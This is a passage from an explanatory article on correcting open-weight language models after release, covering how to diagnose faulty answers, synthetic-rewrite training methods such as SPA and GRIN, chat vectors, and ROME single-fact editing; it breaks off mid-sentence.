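# Correcting a language model after its weights have been released: training, editing, retrieval and the limits set by the original data

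## What a downloaded model is and what can be wrong with its answers

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and change. The developer may or may not publish the training text. Like every language model, an open-weight model gives some wrong answers. Anyone with a copy can try to correct them without the developer's help by training the model further, altering single facts in its weights, or giving it text to read when it answers. Researchers disagree about how far such corrections can go. Some think that a holder with enough effort can repair most faults after release, while others think that the developer's original choice of training data sets a limit that later work moves only a little.

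### What the download contains

Gemma 4 31B, for example, was released by Google in April 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. The assistant version is in a public repository, *gemma-4-31B-it*, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The repository is 62.6 gigabytes, nearly all of it in two files of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model has 30.7 billion parameters, plus about 550 million in the part that processes images, and each parameter takes up two bytes, which accounts for the size.

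The other files are small. A configuration file of under 5 kilobytes describes the architecture so that software can put the parameters in the right places. A tokenizer file lists the about 262,000 tokens (words and word fragments) into which the software splits text before the model processes it. A chat template puts conversations into the format used to train the assistant version. Google also publishes a base version, which is the model before it was turned into an assistant, but Alibaba has not released one for Qwen 3 32B, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Olmo 3*.

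Someone who downloads Gemma 4 does not get the training text or a record of what Google removed from it. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the documentation for the base version, describes the data in four short entries (web documents in over 140 languages, code, mathematics and images) and gives a cutoff date of January 2025. It describes the filtering in equally general terms, listing the removal of child sexual abuse material and certain personal information, and further filters for quality and safety. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) adds that the team filtered the data to keep out benchmark questions and to make the model less likely to recite its training text. Google has also published a summary of the data. AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), an outside assessment, gives the summary's general information section 72.5 out of 100 for transparency and 54.6 for usefulness. None of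 these documents lets a user check whether a particular page was in the training set, so anyone who suspects a gap has to infer it from the model's answers.

A few developers publish their training data as well as the weights. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3, from the American research institute Ai2, with its data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The Abu Dhabi institute IFM did the same in September 2026 for the six models of its K2 Horizon family, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. Users of such models can search the training text for the fact in question.

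### How facts get into the weights

Olmo 3 also illustrates the stages of training well, because its developers report the amounts of data involved. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens from sources such as web pages, scientific papers and code. Midtraining, which some researchers call annealing, used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining volume, of higher-quality text chosen to improve mathematics, code and general question answering. The model then trained on another 50 to 100 billion tokens to learn to handle long documents. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, used example answers first, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, many of them in tasks where a program can check the result. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the stages before post-training took about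 47 days and post-training took about 9.

By volume, nearly all the text from which a model could learn facts comes in the first stage. Post-training has more to do with how the model answers, including whether it answers. The Gemma Team included examples that encourage hedging and refusals, and reports that this improved scores for factual accuracy without lowering other scores.

In pretraining, the model processes text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. If many documents give Canberra as the capital of Australia, "Canberra" becomes the likely continuation of many sentences about the country's capital. A model holds a fact in its weights in the sense that it produces the right answer when the prompt doesn't supply it. The fact isn't contained in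 any single parameter or listed in a file.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) sets two standards for how reliably a model must answer correctly, and the difference between them matters a good deal for correction. The model is asked each question eight times, and *g* = *c* / (*c* + *i*), where *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. A model *encodes* a fact if *g* exceeds one half on at least one of two easy tasks, which are completing a sentence from the source text and answering a direct question in its place. Both tasks supply the source text up to the point where the answer would come. A model *knows* the fact if *g* exceeds one half on all four ordinary questions, which ask for the fact in both directions, with two wordings for each.

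### Why nobody can recall a released model

A company that serves a model from its own computers can replace it for every user at once, but it can no longer do so after publishing the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of filtered training data, quotes the International AI Safety Report on why: nobody can withdraw all the copies that people already hold. Before release, the developer can still change the model. Mistral trained its Large 4 model for three more weeks before it put the weights on Hugging Face in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

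After release, the developer can only publish a better version and hope that people download it. Three weeks after releasing Olmo 3, Ai2 updated its *Olmo 3* announcement to introduce Olmo 3.1, but existing copies of the earlier model did not change. The same applies to smaller fixes. The weight files in the Gemma 4 repository have not changed since release, but about four months later the maintainers repaired several faults in the chat template, including unbalanced markers at the ends of turns. New downloads include the repair, but a server with an earlier copy keeps the old template until its owner downloads the new one.

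This matters in practice because so many copies exist. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reports that the Gemma family passed one billion downloads in August 2026. Downloads overstate the number of separate copies, since one machine may fetch the same files many times. Developers have also published more than 100,000 variants of Gemma, according to a Google count reported in IT之家's *谷歌开源端侧模型家族 Gemma 总下载量破 10 亿次，派生超 10 万个变体* (2026). Correcting the original does not correct a variant whose maker has already changed the weights. The maker would have to repeat the work on the corrected version.

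The same independence protects a holder's own corrections, since Google cannot overwrite them from a distance.

### Four kinds of faulty answer

Wrong answers have different causes, and a remedy that suits one may do nothing for another.

A fact may be missing from a model because the training data never contained it. Gemma 4 31B's weights almost certainly don't contain the winner of a local election held in the spring of 2026, because its pretraining text stops in January 2025. They almost certainly don't contain the rate your employer pays for travel by private car either, if that figure has only appeared in an internal handbook. Public facts can also be missing because the developer filtered them out of the training data. When a fact is missing, the model's reply may be that it has no answer, or it may be a made-up answer.

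A model can also give a wrong answer about a fact that was in its data, because its recall is unreliable and it produces the fact in some circumstances but not in others. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model may name the Boardwalk club when asked where the band Oasis played its first gig, yet fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of 2025, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without "thinking", which means writing out intermediate steps before the answer. With thinking, models recalled 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Developers are especially likely to train on Wikipedia, so the share of missing facts is probably higher for obscure sources, and it was higher for smaller models even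 on this test.

A model may also hold a false or outdated version of a fact. Pope Francis died in April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him in May, after Gemma 4's cutoff. Nearly everything in its pretraining text on the current pope would have named Francis, so the model will probably give that answer with confidence. If asked who succeeded Francis, it would lack the fact because of the same gap in the data. A model learns popular errors the same way. If enough web pages repeat that Napoleon was unusually short, the claim becomes a likely continuation.

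Finally, the model's weights may contain the right information, but its answer may omit or slant it. For example, a user who asks how much paracetamol a healthy adult may take in a day may be told only to see a pharmacist, although the figure is on every packet and the model can supply it in another context. A user who asks about the economic records of two governments may get only the failures of one and the successes of the other.

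### The closed-book and open-book test

A user who knows the right answer can often narrow down the fault with a few minutes of questions. The first step is a closed-book test, in which the user turns off web search and other tools and asks the question with nothing in the prompt that contains the answer. The user asks it eight or ten times, each time in a new conversation, because within one conversation the model tends to repeat its earlier reply. The user also varies the wording and reverses the question, as in the Oasis example. The temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, should stay at the recommended value, which is 1.0 for Gemma 4. At zero, the model gives nearly the same reply to the same prompt every time, so repeating the prompt is pointless.

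Then comes the open-book part. Paste a passage that contains the answer above the question, and ask again.

| Closed-book answers | Answers with the passage in the prompt | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Various wrong answers, or an admission of ignorance | Right | Missing fact |
| Right in some runs or wordings, wrong in others | Right | Unreliable recall |
| The same wrong answer in nearly every run | Right, or sometimes the old answer again | False or outdated version |
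| A refusal, an evasion or the same one-sided account | Little changed, although the passage supplies what was lacking | Withheld or slanted answer |

These patterns are only suggestive. A fact that the model recalls unreliably can seem to be missing, because the right answer may not turn up in a short test. If a model is right one time in ten, the probability that eight independent tries contain no right answer is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. With thirty tries, it falls to about 4%. The encoding task of Calderon and colleagues is a more sensitive check. It gives the model the opening of an article, up to just before the fact, and asks for the rest of the sentence. They turn thinking off for this task, since a model can sometimes reason its way to a fact that it never stored. Multiple-choice questions can also reveal facts that the model recognises but cannot produce, though guessing among four options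 succeeds a quarter of the time.

A consistent wrong answer may also be a guess. A model might say that an obscure chess player is Russian in every run because many chess players are Russian, and this would look just like a stored falsehood. Asking the same question about a player who does not exist helps distinguish the two. If the answer is again "Russian", the model was probably giving a default answer.

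Success in the open-book part shows less than one might think. O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on data from which they had filtered text about potentially dangerous biology. The models lacked the knowledge in their weights but could still use it when the prompt supplied it. A right answer with the passage in view is therefore compatible with a missing fact, with unreliable recall and with an outdated version, and only the closed-book answers can separate these. The open-book part is most useful against withholding: if the model still refuses with the answer in front of it, lack of information is no longer a good explanation. (A small model may simply fail to use a long passage. A harmless question about the same text will usually settle that.)

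Closed-book refusals are harder to interpret. An assistant that has learned to hedge may be declining, as its developer intended, because it lacks the fact. If a base version is available, the user can give it the opening of a paracetamol leaflet and see whether it completes the text with the right figure. *Represented but misread* (2026) makes a similar comparison between the base and post-trained versions of six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and argues that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. A failure by the base version proves little, though, because it could reasonably continue the document in many ways without stating the fact.

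Some bad answers come from the files used to run the model rather than from what it has learned. The base and assistant versions of Gemma 4 use different markers for the end of a text, and the assistant version depends on its chat template, so a wrong or outdated file can spoil replies even when the weights are good. This is worth ruling out before trying to correct the model.

### Three remedies

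Further training, or fine-tuning, continues adjusting the model's parameters on a smaller set of documents or example answers that contain the correction. This produces a new set of weights, which may also change answers that nobody meant to change.

Model editing makes a targeted change to the weights that should alter one fact and leave the rest unchanged. It is suited to correcting a single outdated fact, such as the name of the pope.

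Retrieval makes every question open-book by finding relevant text in an outside collection and adding it to the prompt. It does not change the weights, so without the retrieved text the model gives the same faulty answers as before.

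## The case for training the missing knowledge into the weights

Retrieval leaves the missing knowledge out of the weights. People who favour further training want to put it there, and they see no reason in principle why a holder can't. A model can name the capital of Australia because many documents in its training text give it, in varied wording, whereas an employer's handbook gives its mileage rate once. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, trace much of the difficulty of teaching a model specialised material to this lack of repetition. Language models need many examples of a fact, in varied forms, to learn it dependably, and a small collection of documents doesn't provide them. On this view, the remedy is to supply the repetition by using a language model to rewrite the documents in hundreds or thousands of ways, then training on the results.

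### What the training changes

The usual method is continued pretraining, which applies the procedure from pretraining to new documents. For a document of tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss

*L*(θ) = −Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁; θ)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the token that really comes next. Suppose the handbook contains the sentence "The rate for private cars is 38p a mile." If the model gives "38" a probability of 1%, that token adds 4.6 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At 90%, it adds only 0.1.

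This formula doesn't measure whether the model could answer a question about mileage. The model can lower its loss by associating "38" with the employer and the topic, which would help it answer questions, or with the exact words that come before it, which would not. Much of the work on teaching new facts is about arranging the text so that memorising the exact words isn't enough.

Changing every parameter takes a lot of memory, because the optimisation procedure keeps extra numbers for each one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training small matrices beside them. Where the model would use a weight matrix *W*, the adapted model uses

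*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

Here *r* is the rank, which sets the size of the small matrices, and α is a user-chosen constant that scales the update. If *W* is 4096 by 4096 and *r* is 16, then *B* is 4096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4096. Training adjusts 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers while 16.8 million stay frozen, a ratio of 1 to 128. Afterwards the holder can add the update to *W* permanently or keep it as a small separate file.

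Training fewer parameters limits what the update can do, because it can change that matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions. LoRA also doesn't reduce the shortage of text.

### Why one document is too little

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people so that they could control exactly what the training data contained about each one. A six-sentence biography gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work in a fixed order. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models with the same kinds of question about the other half, after training them on those people's biographies but not on any questions about them.

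With one biography per person, the models learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact over 99% of the time, but they answered only 9.7% of the questions about the held-out people. Repeating the same text did not help. A model with 682 million parameters still failed after 1,350 passes, whether Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned it with LoRA or changed all its parameters. With five biographies per person, in different words and with the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Each kind of variation also helped on its own, with accuracy reaching 41% for five wordings in the same order and 70% for a single wording in five different orders.

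To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's internal state at various points in the biography. For the model that had read one version, the classifier was correct about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. The model had tied the employer to the whole sequence of preceding facts, and a question that contains only the person's name doesn't supply them. Birth dates, which came straight after the name, were the exception, and the model answered 33% of those questions correctly. For the model trained on five shuffled versions, classifiers could predict all six facts near the start of the biography, before any of them had appeared.

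Allen-Zhu and Li advise developers to rewrite rare but important text before pretraining, because fixing the problem in fine-tuning is often too late. Someone correcting a released model can't follow that advice, but the fine-tuning that failed in their experiment was practice at answering questions about other people. Giving the model fresh, varied biographies of the people it had failed on would be a different treatment, closer to what the rewriting methods offer. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varied biographies of some people improved the answers about others who had only one, so a holder may not have to rewrite every page equally.

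Training examples also have to vary the order in which they present a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, always putting the description before the name. The largest model then produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. When the training examples put the name first, accuracy was 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse, where the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Increasing the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples did not change this result. Models make the same inference easily, though, when the sentence is in the prompt.

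The problem extends beyond GPT-3, which is long out of date. The Oasis example from Calderon and colleagues has the same form, and their 2026 standard for knowing a fact requires answers in both directions. Changes to training can help. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train on every text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but the names intact, and report much better answers to reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) introduced a fine-tuning method, BICO, that raised a Llama model's score on one reversal task from zero to about 70%. A simpler option for someone with a handbook is to state each fact both ways round in the training text.

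### Rewriting a small collection into a large one

Writing the variations by hand would take far too long, so researchers have a language model do it. (Synthetic document fine-tuning, covered in a later section, uses similar text to plant a particular claim.) Researchers disagree about how to get useful variety.

EntiGraph, from *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), first lists the entities in a document, such as people, places and ideas. It then prompts a language model to write about how two or three of them are related, and repeats this for many combinations. A document with 20 entities has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples, so the method can produce a lot of text before it runs out of combinations. It also presents the same fact alongside different entities, which makes it harder for the trained model to rely on one fixed sequence of words.

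The test used long articles from QuALITY, a collection with multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 Turbo expanded 1.3 million tokens of articles into 455 million tokens of synthetic text, and Llama 3 8B trained on the result. When the model answered the questions without seeing the articles, each doubling of the synthetic text added about the same number of points to its accuracy.

Llama seems to have learned from the articles rather than from GPT-4 Turbo's own knowledge. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a check in which the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 334 million tokens instead, and accuracy was lower but rose at the same rate. The writing model might also invent details. The same work attributes the high accuracy of EntiGraph's text to the simplicity of the articles, and warns that a complex research paper might lead the model to make more things up.

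Active Reading lets the model choose the variations. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to propose ways of studying a particular document, which might include paraphrasing it, linking it to other knowledge or drawing an analogy. The model then applies each strategy to the document, and the output becomes training text. Models with 8 billion parameters trained this way scored 66% on the SimpleQA questions that Wikipedia can answer and 26% on FinanceBench. SimpleQA tests short factual answers, and FinanceBench is a set of financial questions. The reported relative gains imply that ordinary fine-tuning scored about 16% and 10%.

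They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Wikipedia specialist that outperformed models with hundreds of billions of parameters on factual questions. The training used 1 trillion generated tokens, about a sixth of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3. This is strong evidence that a small model can hold many more facts than it usually does, but few people correcting a model could afford to generate and train on that much text.

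SEAL, introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), finds useful rewrites by trial and error. The model reads a passage and lists its implications. As *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains, the prompt follows a fixed template, and SEAL adds the original passage to the training text. SEAL then fine-tunes a copy of the model on this text and tests it with questions about the passage. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of rewrite that scored well, and the cycle repeats. With small amounts of text, these rewrites teach the model more than rewrites by the stronger GPT-4.1, according to Tang and colleagues. However, SEAL needs questions with known answers and a separate training run to score each attempt.

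SPA, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, is much simpler. It repeatedly gives a language model the source text with one of seven fixed prompts, which ask for:

- an explanation of the key concepts
- a mind map
- a list of implications
- analytical questions with answers
- a case study
- a discussion between two readers
- a teacher's explanation

Each prompt produces an equal share of the training text. The versions for base models also include an instruction to avoid facts that the source doesn't mention, but this doesn't always work. One published sample starts from a passage that names Kings Canyon Avenue and Clovis Avenue as the main roads of a neighbourhood in Fresno. The rewrite describes them as the neighbourhood's eastern and southern boundaries, an error that a holder would teach the model by training on this text.

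### What thousands of rewrites achieve

Tang and colleagues tested SPA on 200 passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the passages, was trained on the rewrites for two epochs, and then answered 974 closed-book questions about the passages. GPT-4.1 judged whether its answers matched the reference answers.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.31% before training. Accuracy was 58.2% with five rewrites per passage, the number in the original SEAL experiment, and 70.74% with 27. With 3,200 rewrites per passage, SPA reached 91.27%. This took about 120 million tokens in total, 4,000 times the length of the source. The model scores 91.38% when the passages are in the prompt, so training closed nearly the whole gap between answering without the passages and answering with them.

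The full results cover two further tests. MultiHop-RAG has questions that require information from several news articles.

| | SQuAD, Qwen2.5-7B | QuALITY, Llama 3 8B | MultiHop-RAG, Qwen2.5-7B | MultiHop-RAG, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 120 million | 455 million | 15 million | 15 million |
| Before training | 31.31% | 39.27% | 60.91% | 73.16% |
| Paraphrases only | 86.86% | – | – | – |
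| Questions and answers only | 89.63% | 52.33% | – | – |
| SEAL | 74.23% | – | – | – |
| EntiGraph | – | 56.22% | 85.42% | 84.31% |
| Active Reading | 90.25% | 51.75% | 83.33% | 84.44% |
| SPA | 91.27% | 57.03% | 86.64% | 88.36% |

On SQuAD, the amount of text seems to matter more than the cleverness of the method. Plain paraphrasing reached 86.86%, and SPA finished only one point ahead of Active Reading. The exception is SEAL, which led when the amount of text was small but stalled as its rewrites became repetitive. Reinforcement learning had trained it to keep producing a kind of rewrite that worked. A standard compression program shrank samples of SEAL's text about 19-fold, compared with about fourfold for SPA's, which is a sign of this repetition.

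The QuALITY results are less encouraging. After training on 455 million tokens, the best model still got more than 40% of the questions wrong, on a test where guessing among four options would get 25% right. SPA's lead on this test is also small. The EntiGraph figure comes from the original experiment, in which the more capable GPT-4 Turbo wrote the text. When Tang and colleagues trained on the same data themselves, they got 54.50% or 55.64%, depending on the software.

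The SQuAD passages come from Wikipedia, and Qwen2.5-7B could already answer 31% of the questions before this training. It may have encoded many of the other facts in pretraining without being able to recall them reliably. Some of the rise to 91% could therefore be better recall of old knowledge, which is useful but easier than learning a handbook from nothing.

The 200 passages contain only about 30,000 tokens, so multiplying them by 4,000 is manageable. A collection of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, would become 4 billion. If the writing model costs $10 per million tokens, the text alone comes to $40,000. Tang and colleagues put the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at about a fiftieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, and a saving of that size would cut the bill to $800. (Both prices are only illustrations, and they leave out the cost of reading the source again for every rewrite.)

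Two training passes then process 8 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 3.4 × 10²⁰ operations. One graphics processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about ten days. A company could do this for material that rarely changes, but would probably not want to repeat it every week.

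Most of the benefit requires much less text. SPA reached 87.68% on SQuAD with 22 million tokens, and gaining the last 3.6 points took more than five times as much. At the lower ratio, a million tokens of source text would become about 730 million. It is uncertain whether either ratio would hold for a larger collection. QuALITY, with 1.3 million tokens of source text, is the closest in size, and its disappointing result came after a 350-fold expansion.

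### Keeping an assistant able to follow instructions

Tang and colleagues trained base models, but most people want to correct an assistant, and continued pretraining can make an assistant worse at following instructions. *DKL* (Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work for this effect and attributes it to a mismatch between two kinds of training. Post-training rewards the model for responding to a request, whereas continued pretraining rewards it for continuing a document. Changes that help with the documents can undo some of what the assistant learned. Someone who holds the weights could repeat the instruction training afterwards, but often doesn't have the developer's examples. A later section covers the wider risk of forgetting and made-up answers.

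Chat vectors offer a way round this. Let θ_B be the weights of the base version and θ_I those of the assistant. The difference θ_I − θ_B, the chat vector, contains everything that post-training changed. The holder trains the base version on the new documents, which changes its weights by Δ, and then adds the chat vector:

θ_B + Δ + (θ_I − θ_B) = θ_I + Δ

The result is the assistant plus whatever the base version learned from the documents. Adding the two sets of changes takes almost no computing, but they were made separately and may not work well together.

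Bhushan and colleagues designed DKL to make the weight change learned on the base version fit the assistant better. They first give the base version the assistant's token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the model's input, because the assistant may have tokens the base version never learned to use, such as those that mark the user's turn. They then train a rank-16 LoRA on the base version, using the documents and some generated questions and answers. Finally, they multiply the resulting weight change, Δ, by a number λ between 0.25 and 1 before adding it to the assistant, and choose the λ that works best in tests.

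Chat vectors raised the closed-book accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct on an IBM technical manual from 53.67% to 71.47%, and DKL raised it to 73.80%. Training took about seven minutes. On ten QuALITY articles, DKL raised accuracy from 17.62% to only 25.75%, and chat vectors reduced it to 11.65%.

Bhushan and colleagues also gave the models retrieved passages, which tests whether they kept the original assistant's ability to use text in the prompt. When the search had found the right QuALITY passage, the original assistant answered 82.31% of questions correctly, compared with 83.85% for DKL and 71.79% for chat vectors. The simpler method, chat vectors, therefore seems to have damaged this ability. This is a narrow test of instruction-following and provides little evidence about how the models handle other requests.

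Both methods need a base version, so a holder of Qwen 3 32B, which comes without one, can use neither.

### Rewarding answers about new facts

A model may recall individual facts from a document but be unable to use them together. *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a weakness of training on example answers, and that reinforcement learning can do better.

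Hou and colleagues built two tests. BLANK uses 776 documents on subjects that were new to Qwen3-4B, some of them Wikipedia-style pages written after its training cutoff. COUNTER uses 252 documents that contradict information already in the model. To make each one, they had Qwen3-4B draft an encyclopedia page and then another model replace the names, dates and other details. Both tests include questions about single facts, questions about two to four facts at once, and questions that require an inference, such as how old someone was when she took a job.

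Reinforcement learning works by making successful attempts more likely, but a model that was never trained on a fact has no successful attempts to reinforce. Every answer gets about the same low reward, so the model has nothing to learn from. When Hou and colleagues tried ordinary reinforcement learning on BLANK, the average score was 1.83%, lower than with no training at all.

Their method, GRIN, begins by training Qwen3-4B on simple questions and answers that the model itself has extracted from each sentence. The model then writes more varied questions with the whole document in view, along with a "golden" answer to each. In the last stage it attempts these questions eight times without the document, and GRIN adds the golden answer to the group as a ninth attempt. Each attempt *i* earns a reward *R*ᵢ, mainly for containing the right key term, and has the advantage

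*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − mean(*R*)

If all eight attempts are wrong and earn 0.5 for correct formatting, while the golden answer earns 2, the mean is 0.67. The golden answer then has an advantage of 1.33, and training moves the model strongly towards it. Once all eight attempts also earn 2, the advantage is zero and the golden answer no longer affects the update. Combining the model's own attempts with an answer from elsewhere is called mixed-policy reinforcement learning. Unlike earlier versions, GRIN does not scale the golden answer's effect by how likely the model already is to give that answer, a scaling that makes the effect vanish for unfamiliar facts.

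The table compares it with Self-Tuning, the method based on example answers that had the best average on both tests.

| Qwen3-4B | BLANK, one fact | BLANK, several facts | BLANK, inference | BLANK, average | COUNTER, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.43% | 1.02% | 0.55% | 4.33% | 2.33% |
| Self-Tuning | 54.54% | 11.43% | 7.10% | 24.30% | 24.59% |
| GRIN | 52.49% | 21.16% | 31.69% | 35.11% | 43.65% |
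| Document in the prompt | 76.54% | 34.81% | 36.61% | 49.32% | 57.54% |

GRIN does no better than Self-Tuning on single facts in BLANK, but it is better at combining them. On inference, it comes within five points of the same model with the document in its prompt. On COUNTER, GRIN also leads on single facts, with 54.64% against Self-Tuning's 35.05%. However, it still gave the original answer in at least one of five attempts on 24.05% of the single-fact questions, compared with 38.14% for Self-Tuning and 89.92% before training.

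The varied questions alone don't explain the gain. When Hou and colleagues used them as ordinary training examples, the BLANK average was 14.11%. Training the competing methods for up to 50 passes didn't close the gap on COUNTER, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Allen-Zhu and Li had already found that repeating the same text is a poor substitute for varying it, and Hou and colleagues did not compare GRIN with thousands of rewrites per document. The benefit also depends on the model. With Llama 3.2 3B, GRIN averaged 30.45% on COUNTER, only about three points above Self-Tuning.

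All of these scores were measured after a single round of training. Hou and colleagues leave open whether a model keeps what it learned in one round when the next begins. This matters to an employer who revises the handbook every few months.

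## The case for editing single facts in the weights

Generating thousands of documents seems excessive for correcting a single fact, such as who the pope is. People who favour model editing think one wrong fact should need one small change. They want to find the place in the weights that produces the wrong answer, alter it in a few seconds without retraining, and leave everything else as it was.

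Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave single-fact editing its standard form in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. On the project's web page, they distinguish knowing a fact from reciting it by rote, because knowledge carries over to other contexts. If an edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model should describe him as a medical man however the question is worded, and its answers about Robert Millikan, another physicist, should stay the same.

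### Tracing a fact to a layer

Models such as GPT-2 are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position on its own. Meng and colleagues investigated which parts matter when GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

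Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. In the first run, the researchers leave the model alone and record its internal state at every layer and token. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one recorded state, at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" becomes much more probable again, that state carries information the model uses to recall the fact.

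Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Most of this recovery seems to come from the MLPs, since restoring an MLP's output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the sentence.

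Knowing where a model recalls a fact may not show where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between locating where a model recalls a fact and editing that fact.

### The ROME update

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first helps to turn the state at a token into a list of numbers, the key. Multiplying the key by the second matrix, *W*, gives another list, the value, which the MLP outputs. Meng and colleagues treat *W* as a store and this multiplication as a lookup, where the key stands for a subject and the value for what the model has learned about it.

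Their editing method is ROME, short for rank-one model editing. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it first computes the key for "Space Needle", taking an average over 50 short random texts placed before the name. It then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's normal output. The search penalises values that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing. Only then does ROME change the weights:

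*W*′ = *W* + *L*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where *L* = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *W* is the existing matrix and *W*′ the edited one.
- *k* is the subject's key and *v* the new value, both written as columns of numbers. The sign ᵀ turns a column into a row.
- *C* is *KKᵀ*, where the columns of *K* are the keys that ordinary text produces at this layer. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia. *C*⁻¹ is its inverse.
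- *L* (Λ in the original) is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value that *W* gives now, divided by a single number.

That division makes the edit exact. Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which is *v*. Many other matrices would also turn *k* into *v*, but this one leaves the smallest total squared error on the pairs already in the store. A column times a row is a matrix of rank one, so the edit has the same form as a LoRA update with *r* = 1, though ROME computes it from a formula instead of training it.

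### How an edit leaks

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but keys with two numbers are enough to show what can go wrong. Let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, so that the store returns every key unchanged. The key to edit is *k* = (1, 0), and its new value is *v* = (0, 1). The denominator is 1, so *L* = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Adding *Lkᵀ* to *W* gives a matrix *W*′ with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

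| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit works, and the key (0, 1) keeps its value because it is at right angles to the edited key. But the key (0.6, 0.8) has a component of 0.6 in the direction of the edited key, so it receives 0.6 of the change. If that key stood for another tower in Seattle, the model might now get that tower's location wrong.

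*C* is meant to limit such leaks. Suppose the sample of text contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.6, 0.8) nine times. The formula then reduces the update's effect on the common key, whose value moves only to about (0.51, 0.89). But the value of the rarer key (0, 1), which the update did not affect before, now moves to about (0.64, 0.36). A real layer has far more dimensions in which to keep keys apart, but ROME still protects common keys more than rare ones when it cannot fully protect both.

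### Early results and later methods

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements that they built. An edit counts as a success if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. On 7,500 of the statements, ROME succeeded 100.0% of the time with GPT-2 XL, and 96.4% of the time when the question was reworded. The model still preferred the right answer for 75.4% of questions about similar subjects, slightly below the 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer also made every edit, but the model then preferred the right answer for only 40.4% of the questions about similar subjects.

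Even so, they presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts and did not intend it for large-scale use. It changes one fact at a time and, as with the reversal curse in fine-tuning, only in one direction, so the reverse statement needs a second edit. Later methods try to make editing more practical, in different ways:

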